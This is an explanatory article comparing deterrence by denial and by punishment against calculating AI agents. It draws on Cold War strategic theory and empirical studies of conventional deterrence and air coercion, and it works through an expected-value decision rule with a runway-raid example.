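# Deterrence by denial versus punishment against calculating AI agents

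## What are denial and punishment, and what counts as a calculating AI agent?

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by changing what it expects to happen if it does. Since the late 1950s, strategists have divided it into two methods. Denial makes the opponent expect its attempt to fail, while punishment threatens a penalty for acting, whether or not the attempt succeeds. Strategists developed the theory for human opponents, above all Cold War governments. Armed forces are now bringing AI systems into their planning, and it is an open question which method works better against a calculating AI agent. Such an agent is an AI system that chooses actions by estimating, explicitly or in effect, their chances of achieving its objective.

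Suppose a state has an AI system that plans air strikes, and the system's objective is to close the runways of a neighbor's air base for three days. It compares many plans and selects a raid by 100 bombers, which it estimates has an 80% chance of success.

The neighbor could respond with denial by bringing in interceptor missiles, spreading its aircraft over several smaller fields, training crews to fill craters within hours, and letting the other side see all of this. If this information reaches the planning system, its estimate of the raid's chance of success might drop to one in five. The raid would then look worse than some other use of the bombers or leaving them on the ground.

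The neighbor could instead use punishment, leaving the base as it is and announcing that it will answer any raid with missile strikes on the attacker's largest port. The raid would still have a four in five chance of closing the runways. The threat can change the system's choice only if the system receives it, connects it with the raid, and gives the port some weight against closing the runways. A government would give the port weight, but a planner that scores plans only by hours of runway closure would not.

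### Snyder's distinction and Schelling's power to hurt

The distinction between denial and punishment comes from the American political scientist Glenn Snyder. Rushby (2025), in *An introduction to deterrence by denial*, traces it to a 1960 article, though Snyder had already published a monograph titled *Deterrence by Denial and Punishment* in January 1959. Snyder understood deterrence broadly, as the power to dissuade another party from doing something against one's own interests, and argued that a state could get this power from "having the capability to deny the other party any gains from the move" as well as from threatening punishment. Snyder had in mind an army that could stop an invader from taking territory. By 1961 Snyder was describing deterrence as making the enemy expect costs and risks that outweigh the gain. Denial reduces the gain the enemy can expect, and punishment adds to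 the cost.

The two methods also differ in how credible an enemy finds them. Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, draws this contrast from the 1959 monograph. Nuclear retaliation would do enormous damage, but the enemy may doubt that the defender would carry it out, since doing so would invite retaliation in turn, and the damage is hard to estimate beforehand. Resistance by troops would do much less damage, but the enemy can be fairly sure of meeting it and can roughly estimate the damage.

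In "The Diplomacy of Violence", the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguishes the power to seize, hold and repel from the power to hurt. Seizing and repelling depend on the enemy's strength, while hurting depends on the enemy's wants and fears. Hurting achieves nothing directly, but the power to hurt is bargaining power, which works only if the victim expects the pain and can avoid it by complying. Anyone who wants to use it therefore has to know "what an adversary treasures and what scares him", make clear which conduct will bring the harm, and give some assurance that good conduct will avert it.

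Schelling observes that forcible action works against weeds and floods as well as armies, whereas suffering requires a victim that "can feel pain or has something to lose". An AI agent may feel nothing and still have something to lose, which is whatever its objective counts. The runway planner's objective doesn't include the port, but a threat to reopen the runways by some other means would bear directly on its score. It is hard for the defender to find out what that score includes.

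Punishment requires the defender to know what the agent values, while denial requires the agent to judge its own chances correctly. Denial also requires the defender to know what the agent is trying to do. For example, crater-filling crews don't help against an agent whose real aim is to make the base use up its interceptors. Still, the defender can often infer the agent's aim from the target and the forces gathering against it, but may have no evidence of how much the agent values different things.

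### Measures that do both

Snyder did not think anyone could draw an absolutely sharp line between denial and punishment. Shooting down bombers, for example, can do both. Suppose that a raid closes the runways if at least 60 of the 100 bombers get through. Air defences that shoot down 20 will not save the runways, so they deny nothing. But the attacker still loses 20 aircraft and their crews, and a government that cares about those crews may call off the raid for that reason alone. Air defences that shoot down 50 make the raid fail and also inflict losses. A workable test is whether the loss would still matter to the attacker if the attack succeeded. To the extent that it would, the defence is punishing.

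Even a weak air defence deters a government a little, because it increases the losses the government would take to win. But a defence that would shoot down 20 bombers does not deter an AI planner that values only hours of runway closure, unless the defence would also shorten the closure or the planner needs those bombers later.

Retaliation can also work as denial. If the neighbor's missiles hit the airfields from which a second wave would fly, they punish the attacking state and also lower the odds of the next raid. Schelling makes a similar point about the early raids on London in 1940. The bombs were pure violence to Londoners, but Churchill and the government saw them as a cause of inefficiency, because they held up transport and kept frightened people from work. A few casualties were not going to coerce the government's decisions. A planning system may respond as Churchill did, or be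 even less affected by the suffering. It would then take the burning port into account only if the bombers' fuel comes through there.

### Deterrence and plain defence

Denial uses the equipment of defence, so the two are easy to confuse. In the passage Yamashita quotes, Snyder says that deterrence works on the enemy's intentions, while defence reduces the enemy's capability to do damage. A missile battery hidden in a forest is pure defence, because it will shoot down bombers but deters nobody if enemy planners did not account for it. A row of convincing dummy launchers cannot shoot down anything but might deter very well.

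Success also means different things for defence and deterrence. In Schelling's example, prisons meant to keep criminals out of mischief by locking them up are judged by how many people they hold, while prisons meant to frighten people out of crime are judged by how few the state has to lock up. Likewise, an interceptor that hits its target is a success for defence but usually a sign that deterrence has already failed.

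The political scientist Michael Mazarr, whose definition Rushby treats as the best current one, emphasizes the attacker's state of mind. He says denial makes an action infeasible or unlikely to succeed, which takes away the aggressor's confidence. He therefore warns against judging deterrence by the military balance alone. In a calculating agent, this confidence is a number, or something that works like one. The agent's perceived odds are its own estimate of its chance of success, which may differ from the true chance. Denial has to lower the perceived odds, whereas defence only has to lower the true chance.

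Denial also helps protect the base when it fails to deter an attack. If the raid comes anyway, the interceptors still fire and the crews still fill the craters. A threat of punishment that fails to deter leaves the base as exposed as before. Schelling says of the American threat to destroy Soviet society that carrying it out would have been useless for stopping the attack. Denial also doesn't depend on knowing who the attacker is. Uribe, Apolis and colleagues (2019), in *Paradigms and Challenges for Deterrence in Cyberspace*, count this as its main advantage on computer networks, where a defender may need weeks or months even to notice an intrusion. They add that "who did it" can mean a machine, its owner, its operator or its location, and that none of these settles who is responsible. Responsibility is even harder to establish when an AI agent is working over the network.

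### Three kinds of AI agent

Systems that fit the definition of a calculating agent can differ considerably in how they choose and in who makes the final decision.

A trained planner learns by playing many simulated contests, and it scores each position by the chance of winning from there. The best-known example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It would give up points late in a game it was winning, because a win by half a point counted the same as a win by twenty. A military planner built this way would literally calculate, and it would also ignore losses that left its chance of winning unchanged. Its developers could make it avoid those losses by including them in the score.

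A language model agent is a large language model that plans and acts through tools or orders over many steps, toward a goal stated in words. It may never compute a probability, but it can still calculate in effect if its choices depend on its chances of success. Its values are much harder to read than a planner's score because they depend on the wording of the goal and on everything the model absorbed in training, including a vast amount of human writing in which retaliation is something to fear. A defender in another country will know less about the model than the engineers who built it, and even they struggle to trace the reasoning behind a particular output, as Lonergan (2025) points out in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

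An AI adviser estimates odds and proposes plans, and a human principal decides. (The principal is the person, organization or state an AI agent acts for.) The adviser may be a trained planner or a language model. A threat to the port can deter here because the commander or minister cares about the port, even if the software does not. Denial, though, still depends on the software's estimate. If the adviser overlooks interceptors and reports an 80 percent chance of success, and the commander believes it, those interceptors do not deter the commander.

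Most of the systems that armed forces have announced are advisers, at least in the United States, where the public evidence is fairly good. In January 2026 the Department of War, as the US Defense Department now calls itself, issued an AI strategy that includes a project named Agent Network. The project is meant to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). That wording leaves room for a lot of autonomy. The department's June launch announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes a narrower role, in which the agents scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, but do not select or strike targets on their own. Outsiders may find it hard to check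 how this works in practice. The office that leads the project has since been renamed the Super Intelligence Office, and *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts are urging it to tell the public more, as it did under its old name.

The US Pacific and European commands also use planning agents, through a program called Thunderforge. *Breaking Defense Highlights Agentic AI for Faster Military Mission Planning* (2026) describes a test in which planning teams finished their mission analysis 36 percent faster, with output at least as good as that of control groups. The item promotes an eBook from the vendor Scale AI and does not name the organization that ran the test. Faster planning is also not evidence that the agents judge odds well. General-purpose models are spreading too. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT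 join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that in August 2026 the Pentagon added two more commercial chatbots to the one its staff already had.

Some plans go beyond advice. Lawrence (2026), in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, reports that Army Cyber Command has mapped out a whole Cyber Protection Team made of agents, with network analysts among the roles. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes the next steps toward a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. Trained planners need simulators to learn in, and the January strategy includes a project for AI-enabled simulation, though simulators have many other uses.

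### The claim

A defender will deter a calculating agent more reliably by making success look less likely than by threatening retaliation, because the agent bases its choices on its chances of success and may not value what retaliation would destroy.

The argument relies on two claims, that the agent calculates and that it may not value the port. Denial should work because the agent calculates, but an agent that calculates and also cares about the port may respond to a credible threat of punishment at least as steadily as a government would. Punishment could fail if the agent does not value the port, but that alone is no reason to expect denial to work. A missile on a fixed course does not value the port, but it does not weigh its chances of success either, so it cannot be deterred and only defences can stop it.

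This argument differs from the one Yamashita draws from Snyder, in which punishment is weak because the defender might not dare to carry it out. Here the weakness lies with the target, so even a defender with perfect resolve would face it. Lonergan lists the choice between denial and punishment among the questions researchers should now test, but with AI as a tool of the deterring state. In the claim considered here, the AI agent is the party to deter.

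Schelling came close to the second half of the reason in 1966, when he discussed drivers who bully their way through an intersection. They rely on the other driver to value his car or his limbs enough to give way, so "the threat of pure damage will not work against an unmanned vehicle." Driverless cars now do give way, because their engineers programmed the route-planning software to penalize collisions. An unmanned system can therefore respond to threatened damage if its developers built it to. Whether a particular military agent resembles the driverless car or the runway planner depends on its developers' choices, which a defender will seldom be able to inspect.

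## Has denial worked better than punishment against human opponents?

Denial has worked better than punishment in conventional war, while punishment has worked best when the threat is nuclear. Many strategists already preferred denial for human opponents, so evidence that AI agents respond to it would not by itself show that they differ from humans. The claim about calculating agents adds something new only if denial's advantage over punishment is larger for them than for governments.

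### Attackers who expect a quick victory

The standard study is *Conventional Deterrence* (1983), in which the political scientist John Mearsheimer examined what makes a government attack when two large armies face each other in a crisis. He looked closely at why Britain and France did not strike Germany in 1939, why Germany struck them in 1940, and how Israel and Egypt went to war, among other decisions. He covered only the age of the tank and excluded guerrilla wars and episodes dominated by naval and air warfare, such as Pearl Harbor.

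His answer was that attackers go ahead when they expect a quick victory with few losses. Karl Mueller, a RAND Corporation analyst, summarizes the pattern in a chapter of *Deterrence in the 21st Century*, edited by Osinga and Sweijs (2021). Industrialized states attacked each other only when they expected a short war with fairly low losses. They stayed out of wars of attrition, even ones they might have won.

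In a 2018 interview, also titled *Conventional Deterrence*, Mearsheimer cites Hitler's generals, who at first prevented an attack on France after Poland fell in September 1939. He says generals resist in such cases mainly because they doubt they can achieve their goals. Over the winter the Germans adopted a new plan that sent their tanks through the Ardennes forest, and in May 1940 they attacked and overran France in six weeks. The Germans had changed their estimate of the odds even though the French army was not much weaker, which fits Mearsheimer's view that deterrence depends more on strategy than on troop numbers.

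Mueller, however, classifies Mearsheimer's main argument as punishment, which is the most serious problem for anyone who cites it in favor of denial. An army that might lose can still threaten the attacker with losses that outweigh the gains of winning. Those losses would still matter to the attacker after a victory, so Mueller calls this punitive resistance. Mearsheimer had defined punishment as destroying an opponent's civilians and industry, so under his definition heavy battlefield losses counted as part of denial.

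Some governments also attack when their odds are poor. Mearsheimer himself names Japan in 1941 and Egypt in 1973 as the classic cases, in which political pressure outweighed poor military prospects. Egypt chose a limited aim, so Israel's ability to win an all-out war was not enough to deter it. *Mearsheimer's Folly*, an article about NATO's credibility, criticizes his forecast for Europe for ignoring the idea that a war of attrition favored the Warsaw Pact. If Soviet planners believed this, the prospect of a long war would have deterred them less than he supposed.

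Huth (1988), in *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War*, tried to measure how often the pattern holds, which case studies cannot show. He studied 58 crises between 1885 and 1983 in which one state threatened another and a third state, the defender, stepped in to protect the target. Deterrence succeeded in 34 of them. Using probit analysis, a kind of regression for yes-or-no outcomes, he found that success was more likely when the defender could deny the attacker a quick and decisive victory. An earlier study of 54 cases, *What Makes Deterrence Work?* (Huth and Russett, 1984), found that success was associated with a local military balance in the defender's favor but not with a formal alliance.

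Two other political scientists, Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, reviewed the same history and accepted only 10 of the cases as genuine tests of deterrence, with at most two successes. Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, argues that the way crises begin creates a more basic problem than how cases are coded. An attacker who believes that the defender will fight usually does not start a crisis. Those who start one anyway tend to be unusually determined, so credible threats can look ineffective in a sample of crises. We can therefore infer little from the 34 successes about how often strong defences or threats of retaliation deter in general.

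Signorino and Tarar (2006), in *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence*, reanalyzed the 58 crises with a model in which the attacker anticipates what the defender will do. They measured the immediate balance by comparing the ground troops each side had in forward positions and could send to the fighting at once. They found that this balance still mattered and, contrary to Huth, that a defender's nuclear weapons also helped to deter. Their model matches over 96 percent of the attackers' decisions, but this is less impressive than it sounds because they estimated 21 coefficients from 58 crises. A troop ratio also cannot separate denial from punishment, since extra troops at the border strengthen both.

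### Bombing armies and bombing cities

Air campaigns allow a cleaner comparison, because a state's choice of target, such as an army or a city, usually shows whether it is using denial or punishment. In *Bombing to Win*, Pape (1996) examined 33 campaigns from 1917 to 1991 in which one side tried to force a government or armed group to give up something important. He split some of them where conditions changed partway through, which gave him 40 cases.

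For each case, he rated civilian vulnerability as high if at least 1 percent of the population might die despite the best precautions. He rated military vulnerability as high if the target could not be sure of taking or holding the disputed territory even with extra effort. He then checked whether the target met the demands before its final defeat. The right-hand column leaves out the four cases that involved nuclear threats.

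| Condition of the target | Gave in, all 40 cases | Gave in, 36 conventional cases |
|---|---|---|
| High military vulnerability | 14 of 17 | 12 of 15 |
| Lower military vulnerability | 2 of 23 | 0 of 21 |
| High civilian vulnerability | 8 of 16 | 4 of 12 |
| Lower civilian vulnerability | 8 of 24 | 8 of 24 |

In the conventional cases, the danger to civilians made no difference, since a third of the targets gave in either way. No target gave in to conventional bombing while its military position was still reasonably sound.

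From 1965 to 1968 the United States bombed North Vietnam heavily and gained nothing. A similar campaign in 1972 killed fewer civilians, yet it led the North to negotiate. Pape, in *Hammer and Anvil* (2022), attributes the difference to the North's change of strategy. Bombing could do little against guerrilla warfare, but by 1972 the North had launched a large conventional invasion, which American aircraft and South Vietnamese troops together could stop.

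Horowitz and Reiter (2001), in *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?*, ran a separate statistical test on attempts at air coercion from 1917 to 1999 and got the same main result. Military vulnerability made success more likely, and civilian vulnerability had no effect. Air coercion succeeded in 19 of the 53 cases they counted, according to The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013).

The best criticism of Pape is that his measure of denial is very close to a measure of outright defeat. At the top of his scale, the target is almost certain to lose the territory, so a government that gives in at that point may only be recognizing that it has lost. An Air University essay, also called *Bombing to Win*, argues that surrender after a decisive victory should count as a failure of coercion, and that denial therefore failed in both main theaters of the Second World War. Pape counts Germany in 1945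 as a failure but Japan as a success. He also concedes that successful coercion usually takes nearly as long, and costs nearly as much, as fighting to the finish. According to War on the Rocks, other scholars found his categories of bombing strategy too mechanistic.

Pape studied how to make an opponent change course, which he considers harder than deterring it from acting. Most of his targets were already at war and could learn their odds from the fighting, but for deterrence by denial to work, an attacker must judge its odds correctly before it has lost anything. Pape's results are good evidence that governments already at war care more about their chances of success than about civilian suffering, but weaker evidence about what would have stopped them from going to war.

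### Getting caught and getting stopped

Research on crime seems to point the same way. In a 2013 review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people much more than the severity of the sentence, and that making long prison terms longer deters little additional crime.

Certainty of detection is mostly a feature of punishment, so this gives little support to denial. Suppose the police always catch a burglar a week after the burglary. He still takes the jewels, and the prospect of getting caught deters him only because he dislikes what follows. A good safe deters by denial, because it stops him from getting the jewels.

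*The Cyber Deterrence Problem* (Brantly, 2018) quotes the political scientist Charles Glaser's list of what an attacker considers: what it would gain, how likely it is to gain it, what punishment the defender would impose, and how likely the defender is to impose it. Denial lowers the chance of the gain, while detection raises the chance of punishment. Raising that chance from 10 percent to 100 percent does not deter an attacker that does not mind the punishment.

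Police work often combines denial and punishment. Nagin distinguishes officers who act as sentinels, whose presence keeps an offence from happening, from officers who arrest people afterwards, and finds better evidence that the sentinels deter crime. An officer outside a jewelry shop threatens robbers with arrest but also makes the robbery harder to complete. Detection on a computer network can help with denial if the defender notices an intruder early enough to lock it out, but finding its traces a month later helps only with punishment.

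### Where punishment works better

Nuclear weapons are the main exception to the preference for denial. A defence that shot down 90 of the 100 bombers in the runway example would easily defeat the raid. If the attacker fired 100 nuclear warheads at 100 cities, a defence that stopped 90 would still leave ten cities in ruins. Denial therefore has to be nearly perfect against nuclear weapons, whereas a threat of retaliation can work even if only a few weapons would get through. Retaliation is also hard to prevent when some weapons are on submarines that the attacker cannot find.

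Mearsheimer accepts this. He regards the threat of immediate, massive punishment of civilians as central to nuclear deterrence and unimportant in the conventional kind. One of his two reasons for thinking the United States unlikely to attack North Korea is that the North could use its nuclear weapons against South Korea and Japan. North Korea could not hope to defeat American forces, so denial alone would not protect it. (His other reason is that China would intervene.)

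The side making the threat succeeded in all four nuclear cases in Pape's study, including two in which the target's military position was not especially bad. But four cases are very few, and nuclear threats were never the only pressure. In the 1956 Suez crisis, for example, Britain faced both Soviet threats and American financial pressure, and many historians consider the financial pressure more important.

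Governments with nuclear weapons have not relied on punishment alone. The United States came close in the 1950s, when it planned to answer many conventional attacks with nuclear retaliation. Once the Soviet Union could retaliate too, that threat became harder to believe, and within a decade American planners were again investing in conventional forces. Mueller finds it odd that Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea do not show more confidence in their nuclear weapons. A plausible explanation is that a threat of nuclear retaliation is believable when a state's survival is at stake, but much less so when the dispute is over a border post.

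Punishment can also be the only deterrent a defender can afford. Brantly's example is Iron Dome, the Israeli system that shoots down rockets. Israel fires two interceptors, at about $50,000 each, against a rocket that costs Hamas $500 to $1,000, so the defence is 100 to 200 times as expensive as the attack, before counting the batteries that launch the interceptors. The comparison leaves out the value of what the rocket would have hit, so Iron Dome may still be worth buying. But an attacker who can afford many more rockets can exhaust such a defence. A defence can also be expensive and incomplete, like France's Maginot Line, which the Germans went around in 1940.

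### What carries over to machines

Mearsheimer said in 2018 that he did not expect autonomous weapons and AI to make conventional deterrence any more or less likely to work. But he was answering a question about weapons, and he gave no sign of considering software that would choose whether to attack.

The parts of the human record that depend on expected success should apply best to AI agents. An AI planner that scores plans only by hours of runway closure has the same reason as Hitler's generals to reject one that will probably fail, provided that it judges the plan correctly. Pape's conventional cases are even closer to how AI agents are claimed to behave, since the targets gave in when their military prospects collapsed and seem to have been unmoved by the danger to civilians. These cases are also a demanding baseline, because if punishing civilians had no measurable effect on governments,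 an AI agent can hardly respond to punishment less.

Part of denial's success against human opponents depended on what people value. The governments Mearsheimer studied avoided wars of attrition because they did not want to lose soldiers and money to win. Such losses would not deter an AI planner whose score leaves them out. Some defences would therefore deter this planner less than they deter people, but denial's advantage over punishment could still be larger against it.

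Fear sometimes made threats of punishment more effective than the facts justified. Mueller describes how an exaggerated fear of German bombing helped persuade Britain to abandon Czechoslovakia in 1938. Overestimating the damage to cities would not sway an agent that places no value on them.

Pride and domestic politics mattered too. Signorino and Tarar found that attackers were more content to leave things as they were when the defender matched their military preparations without going further. The researchers interpret this as letting the attacker back down without losing face. They also found that democratic defenders were more likely to fight, perhaps because voters punish leaders who back down. A trained planner doesn't need to save face or answer to voters, but its principal may.

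Japan in 1941 is harder to classify. Its leaders attacked a stronger country because, as Mueller puts it, war seemed the least bad of several unappealing options. That decision involved pride and desperation, but a machine could make a similar one without either. If its objective gives no reward for holding back, even a poor chance of success may be worth taking.

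## How does a calculating agent decide whether an attack is worth trying?

A calculating agent attacks when it expects more from attacking than from holding back. Besides its chances of success, it weighs what it would gain by winning, what it would lose by failing, how much retaliation would harm it, and what else it could do with its forces. A simple formula combines these and gives the odds of success below which the agent holds back.

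### The decision rule

Cold War formulas dealt mainly with retaliation. Yamashita gives one by the political scientist Alexander George, in which the attacker compares the harm from retaliation with the benefit it would get if the defender did not retaliate, each multiplied by its probability. Vick (1983), in *Some Thoughts on Deterrence*, works through similar examples. If the attacker has an 80% chance of suffering retaliation, which it values at −10, and a 20% chance of escaping it, which it values at 10, the attack is worth −6. In both, the attacker gets what it wants unless the defender retaliates. Neither has a separate term for the chance that the attack fails, which denial tries to raise.

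A rule that covers denial as well needs one probability for success and another for retaliation. Suppose first that nobody will retaliate. The agent believes the attack will succeed with probability p, and it values success at V. If the attack fails, which has probability 1 − p, the agent loses L. On average, the attack is worth pV − (1 − p)L to the agent.

Now add the threat. The defender threatens a loss of C, and the agent puts the chance of retaliation at q. The penalty weight, w, is how much the agent's choices respond to that loss, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). The threat therefore takes qwC off the value of attacking, whether or not the attack succeeds. Last comes S, the value of holding back, which is whatever the agent expects from waiting or from the best other use of its forces. The agent attacks when

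pV − (1 − p)L − qwC > S

Collecting the terms with p on one side gives p(V + L) > S + L + qwC. Dividing by V + L gives the deterrence threshold, the perceived odds below which the agent prefers to hold back:

p∗ = (S + L + qwC) / (V + L)

The rule makes at least one important simplification by treating retaliation as equally likely whether the attack succeeds or fails. But a successful first strike might destroy the missiles the defender would have used to retaliate.

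Suppose the planner from the earlier example values closing the runways at 100 points, a failed raid at −20, and holding back at 0. The neighbor threatens to destroy a port worth 200 points to the planner, and the planner sees a 50% chance that the neighbor will follow through. If the planner thinks the raid has a 60% chance of success, the raid is worth 60 − 8 = 52 points before accounting for the threat. The threat then lowers that value by up to 100 points (50% of 200), depending on the penalty weight.

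| Penalty weight | Value of attacking at 60% odds | Deterrence threshold | Threatened loss needed to deter at 60% odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 17% | No loss is enough |
| 0.1 | 42 | 25% | 1,040 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 58% | 208 |
| 1 | −48 | 100% | 104 |

An agent that gives the port its full weight would hold back even if it were almost certain to win, while an agent that gives the port no weight attacks.

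Vick warns that the numbers in such examples are arbitrary and suggest a precision that nobody can achieve in practice. This objection is fair when the attacker is a government, but weaker when it is a trained planner, because the planner's developers had to choose what earns or loses points. A language model agent may have no such list of numbers, and the rule is at best a summary of how the agent tends to behave.

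Researchers give language models explicit scores to study whether they will decline to answer questions they are unsure about. One of the scoring rules in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) awards 1 point for a correct answer, deducts 3 for a wrong one and gives 0 for "I don't know". The formula puts the threshold at 3/(1 + 3), or 75%. *I-CALM* (2026) gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". Those 0.4 points are the value of holding back, and they raise the threshold from 50% to 70%. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cautions that such a scoring rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that the model knows its true odds of being right.

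### Why threats and defences work differently

The formula multiplies the threatened loss by the penalty weight. If the weight is 0, the raid is worth 52 points whether the neighbor threatens one port or every city in the country. If the weight is small but not 0, a large enough threat will in principle deter the agent, but at a weight of 0.1 the neighbor has to threaten ten times the loss that would deter an agent with a weight of 1. The weight depends on how developers and principals set the agent's goals.

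Lower perceived odds of success make the raid less attractive to any agent that wants the objective, whatever the penalty weight is. In the example, each percentage-point drop in those odds lowers the value of attacking by 1.2 points, because the agent becomes less likely to gain 100 and more likely to lose 20.

But the odds may have to fall a long way. To deter the agent with no penalty weight, the neighbor has to bring the perceived odds down from 60% to below 17%. Cutting them to 20%, as the interceptors and repair crews did in the earlier example, would leave the raid worth 4 points, and the planner would hold back only if it had something better to do with the bombers. The neighbor also can't work out the threshold, because it doesn't know V, L or S. It knows only that more denial makes an attack less attractive if the agent notices it, whereas more punishment may have no effect.

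The effects of denial and punishment also add up. At a penalty weight of 0.1, the threat to the port is far too weak to deter the raid by itself, but it raises the threshold from 17% to 25%, so the defences don't have to reduce the raid's chance of success as much. A defender who is unsure of the weight therefore has some reason to keep a threat it already has, though less reason to add a new one.

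Vick's analysis favors punishment in one respect, because a tiny chance of an enormous loss is enough to deter an attacker that maximizes expected value. Vick argues that people don't behave this way, because they treat very small probabilities as zero. For example, they board airliners despite a small chance of dying. A machine that does not round small probabilities down, and whose penalty weight is above 0, could therefore be easier to deter with an unlikely but terrible punishment than a human leader would be.

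### When failure costs nothing

Denial also can't deter an agent that ignores retaliation, loses nothing by failing and gains nothing by holding back. The numerator of the formula is then zero, and so is the threshold. A raid with a 1% chance of success is worth 1 point and holding back is worth 0, so the agent attacks. Better defences may well stop the raid, but they can only bring its value close to zero, never below it, so the agent still tries.

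Against an agent like this, punishment is more useful than denial if the agent gives the penalty any weight. If failure itself does the agent no harm and the penalty has a weight of 0.1, the threat to the port would set a threshold of 10%.

Ordinary AI tests often create the same incentive. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that grading answers only as right or wrong amounts to setting a confidence threshold of zero. A wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know", so a model maximizes its expected score by always guessing.

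AI planners can have the same incentive, and raising the penalty for failure doesn't necessarily remove it. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) considers an agent that tries to reach a goal at minimum cost but may end up in a state from which the goal is unreachable. In one design, the agent incurs a fixed penalty, D, for such a dead end. Giving up also incurs D, so the agent gives up once the expected cost of continuing reaches D.

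Suppose this agent can make one attempt, which uses up 1 unit and succeeds with probability p. If it fails, it reaches a dead end and loses another D units as a penalty. It also loses D if it gives up without trying. Its average loss is therefore 1 + (1 − p)D if it tries and D if it gives up, so it tries whenever p is above 1/D. With a penalty of 4, it tries if its chance of success is above 25%. With a penalty of 500, it tries if the chance is above 0.2%. A higher penalty makes the agent more willing to try because the same penalty applies if it never tries. The penalty would deter the agent only if it were larger for failing than for holding back.

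Kolobov and colleagues tested their planner with a penalty of 500. On every problem, this was high enough that the resulting plan was also optimal for a planner that puts the chance of success first and uses cost only to break ties. They know of no principled way to choose the penalty, though they say a workable value is usually easy to guess. A defender facing a planner that uses such a penalty would therefore be relying on a value that an engineer had guessed.

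### What makes failure costly

Lost forces are the most obvious harm from a failed attack. Bombers shot down in a failed raid can't fly the next one, so a planner responsible for a whole campaign has reason to protect them. A planner that developers score on a single raid has no such reason, and neither does a campaign planner on the last day of the campaign. Losses that the agent would suffer even in a successful raid count as punishment instead.

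A failed attempt can also give away a secret. An intruder who breaks into a network through an unknown software flaw may reveal it to the defender, who can then repair it. After a failed air raid, the defenders may learn which route the bombers took and how they tried to confuse the radar. Losing the secret, too, matters only to an agent that expects to need it again. An agent that can make many attempts with few resources and without revealing much loses almost nothing when one fails.

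The agent also has to count the other attacks it gives up. Bombers that attack the runways today can't attack a bridge. The agent gives up the bridge whether or not the raid works, so the formula counts the bridge in the value of holding back. If attacking the bridge is worth 40 points, the threshold for the runway raid rises from 17% to 50%. This protects the runways, but it doesn't help the defender much if the bridge is also theirs.

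Holding back can also have a negative value, as it seemed to for Japan's leaders in 1941. If holding back is worth −20 in the example, failing is no worse than holding back, and an agent with no penalty weight will attack whenever its chance of success is above zero.

### Dividing a budget between denial and punishment

*Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (Nakao, 2019) describes a two-player game in which a defender divides a fixed military capacity between denial and punishment. The aggressor sees the split and either fights or leaves things as they are. The defender doesn't know how content the aggressor is with the status quo, so it chooses the split that makes war least likely.

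The result depends mostly on how each kind of force affects the aggressor. Each unit of punishment adds the same amount of harm, since even a weak party can hurt civilians. Denial changes the aggressor's chance of winning, and the stronger side gets a disproportionate advantage. In Nakao's numerical example, the aggressor has 2 units of fighting force. A defender with 1 unit wins 11% of the time, one with 2 units wins 50%, and one with 4 units wins 89%. The first unit of denial therefore adds little to the defender's chance of winning, the next few add a lot, and later ones add little again.

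Winning is worth 10 points more to this aggressor than losing, and each unit of punishment takes 2 points off the value of attacking. If the defender has 1 unit of capacity to split between denial and punishment, punishment is better, because denial would take off only 1.1 points. With 2 units, denial is better, because it takes off 5 points and punishment takes off 4. With 4 units, the best choice is 2.86 units of denial and 1.14 of punishment. The defender should use only punishment below a capacity of 1.51, only denial between 1.51 and 2.86, and both above 2.86. If each unit of punishment took off more than about 2.65 points, punishment alone would be best at every capacity.

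Nakao matches these ranges to North Korea and terrorist organizations (punishment only), Germany, Italy and Japan (denial only), and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (both). Germany, Italy and Japan fit only loosely, because American nuclear weapons also protect them. Nakao acknowledges that a two-player model can't represent alliances.

The model has no penalty weight, but one is easy to add as a multiplier on the harm from each unit of punishment. At a weight of 0.1, the range of capacities at which the defender should buy only denial grows from 1.51–2.86 to about 0.40–5.77. At a weight of 0, denial is the better purchase at every capacity. This supports the case for denial against AI agents, but it also leaves weak defenders worse off. Half a unit of denial gives a defender only a 1.5% chance of winning, which would deter hardly anyone. Against an agent that ignores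 punishment, a country in North Korea's position would lose the only deterrent it can afford.

Nakao's model favors both methods by assuming that punishment always follows an attack, so nobody doubts the defender's resolve, and that the aggressor judges the defender's strength correctly. Di Lonardo, Kavakli and Tyson, in *Denial and Punishment in Deterrence*, drop the assumption about resolve. They argue that investing in denial may signal that a leader is unwilling to punish, because leaders who won't retaliate have no other way to deter. If the returns on denial are uncertain, the investment can then undermine deterrence. This should matter less against an agent with a penalty weight near 0, because the threat of punishment would have little effect on it anyway.

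### Agents that avoid risk or follow a cutoff

So far the agent has valued a gamble at its average result. Many people take a risk only if the average result is better than what they could get for certain, and some AI agents may do the same. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) applies the standard economic description of risk attitudes to language models. An agent avoids risk if each extra point is worth less to it than the last, and seeks risk if each extra point is worth more.

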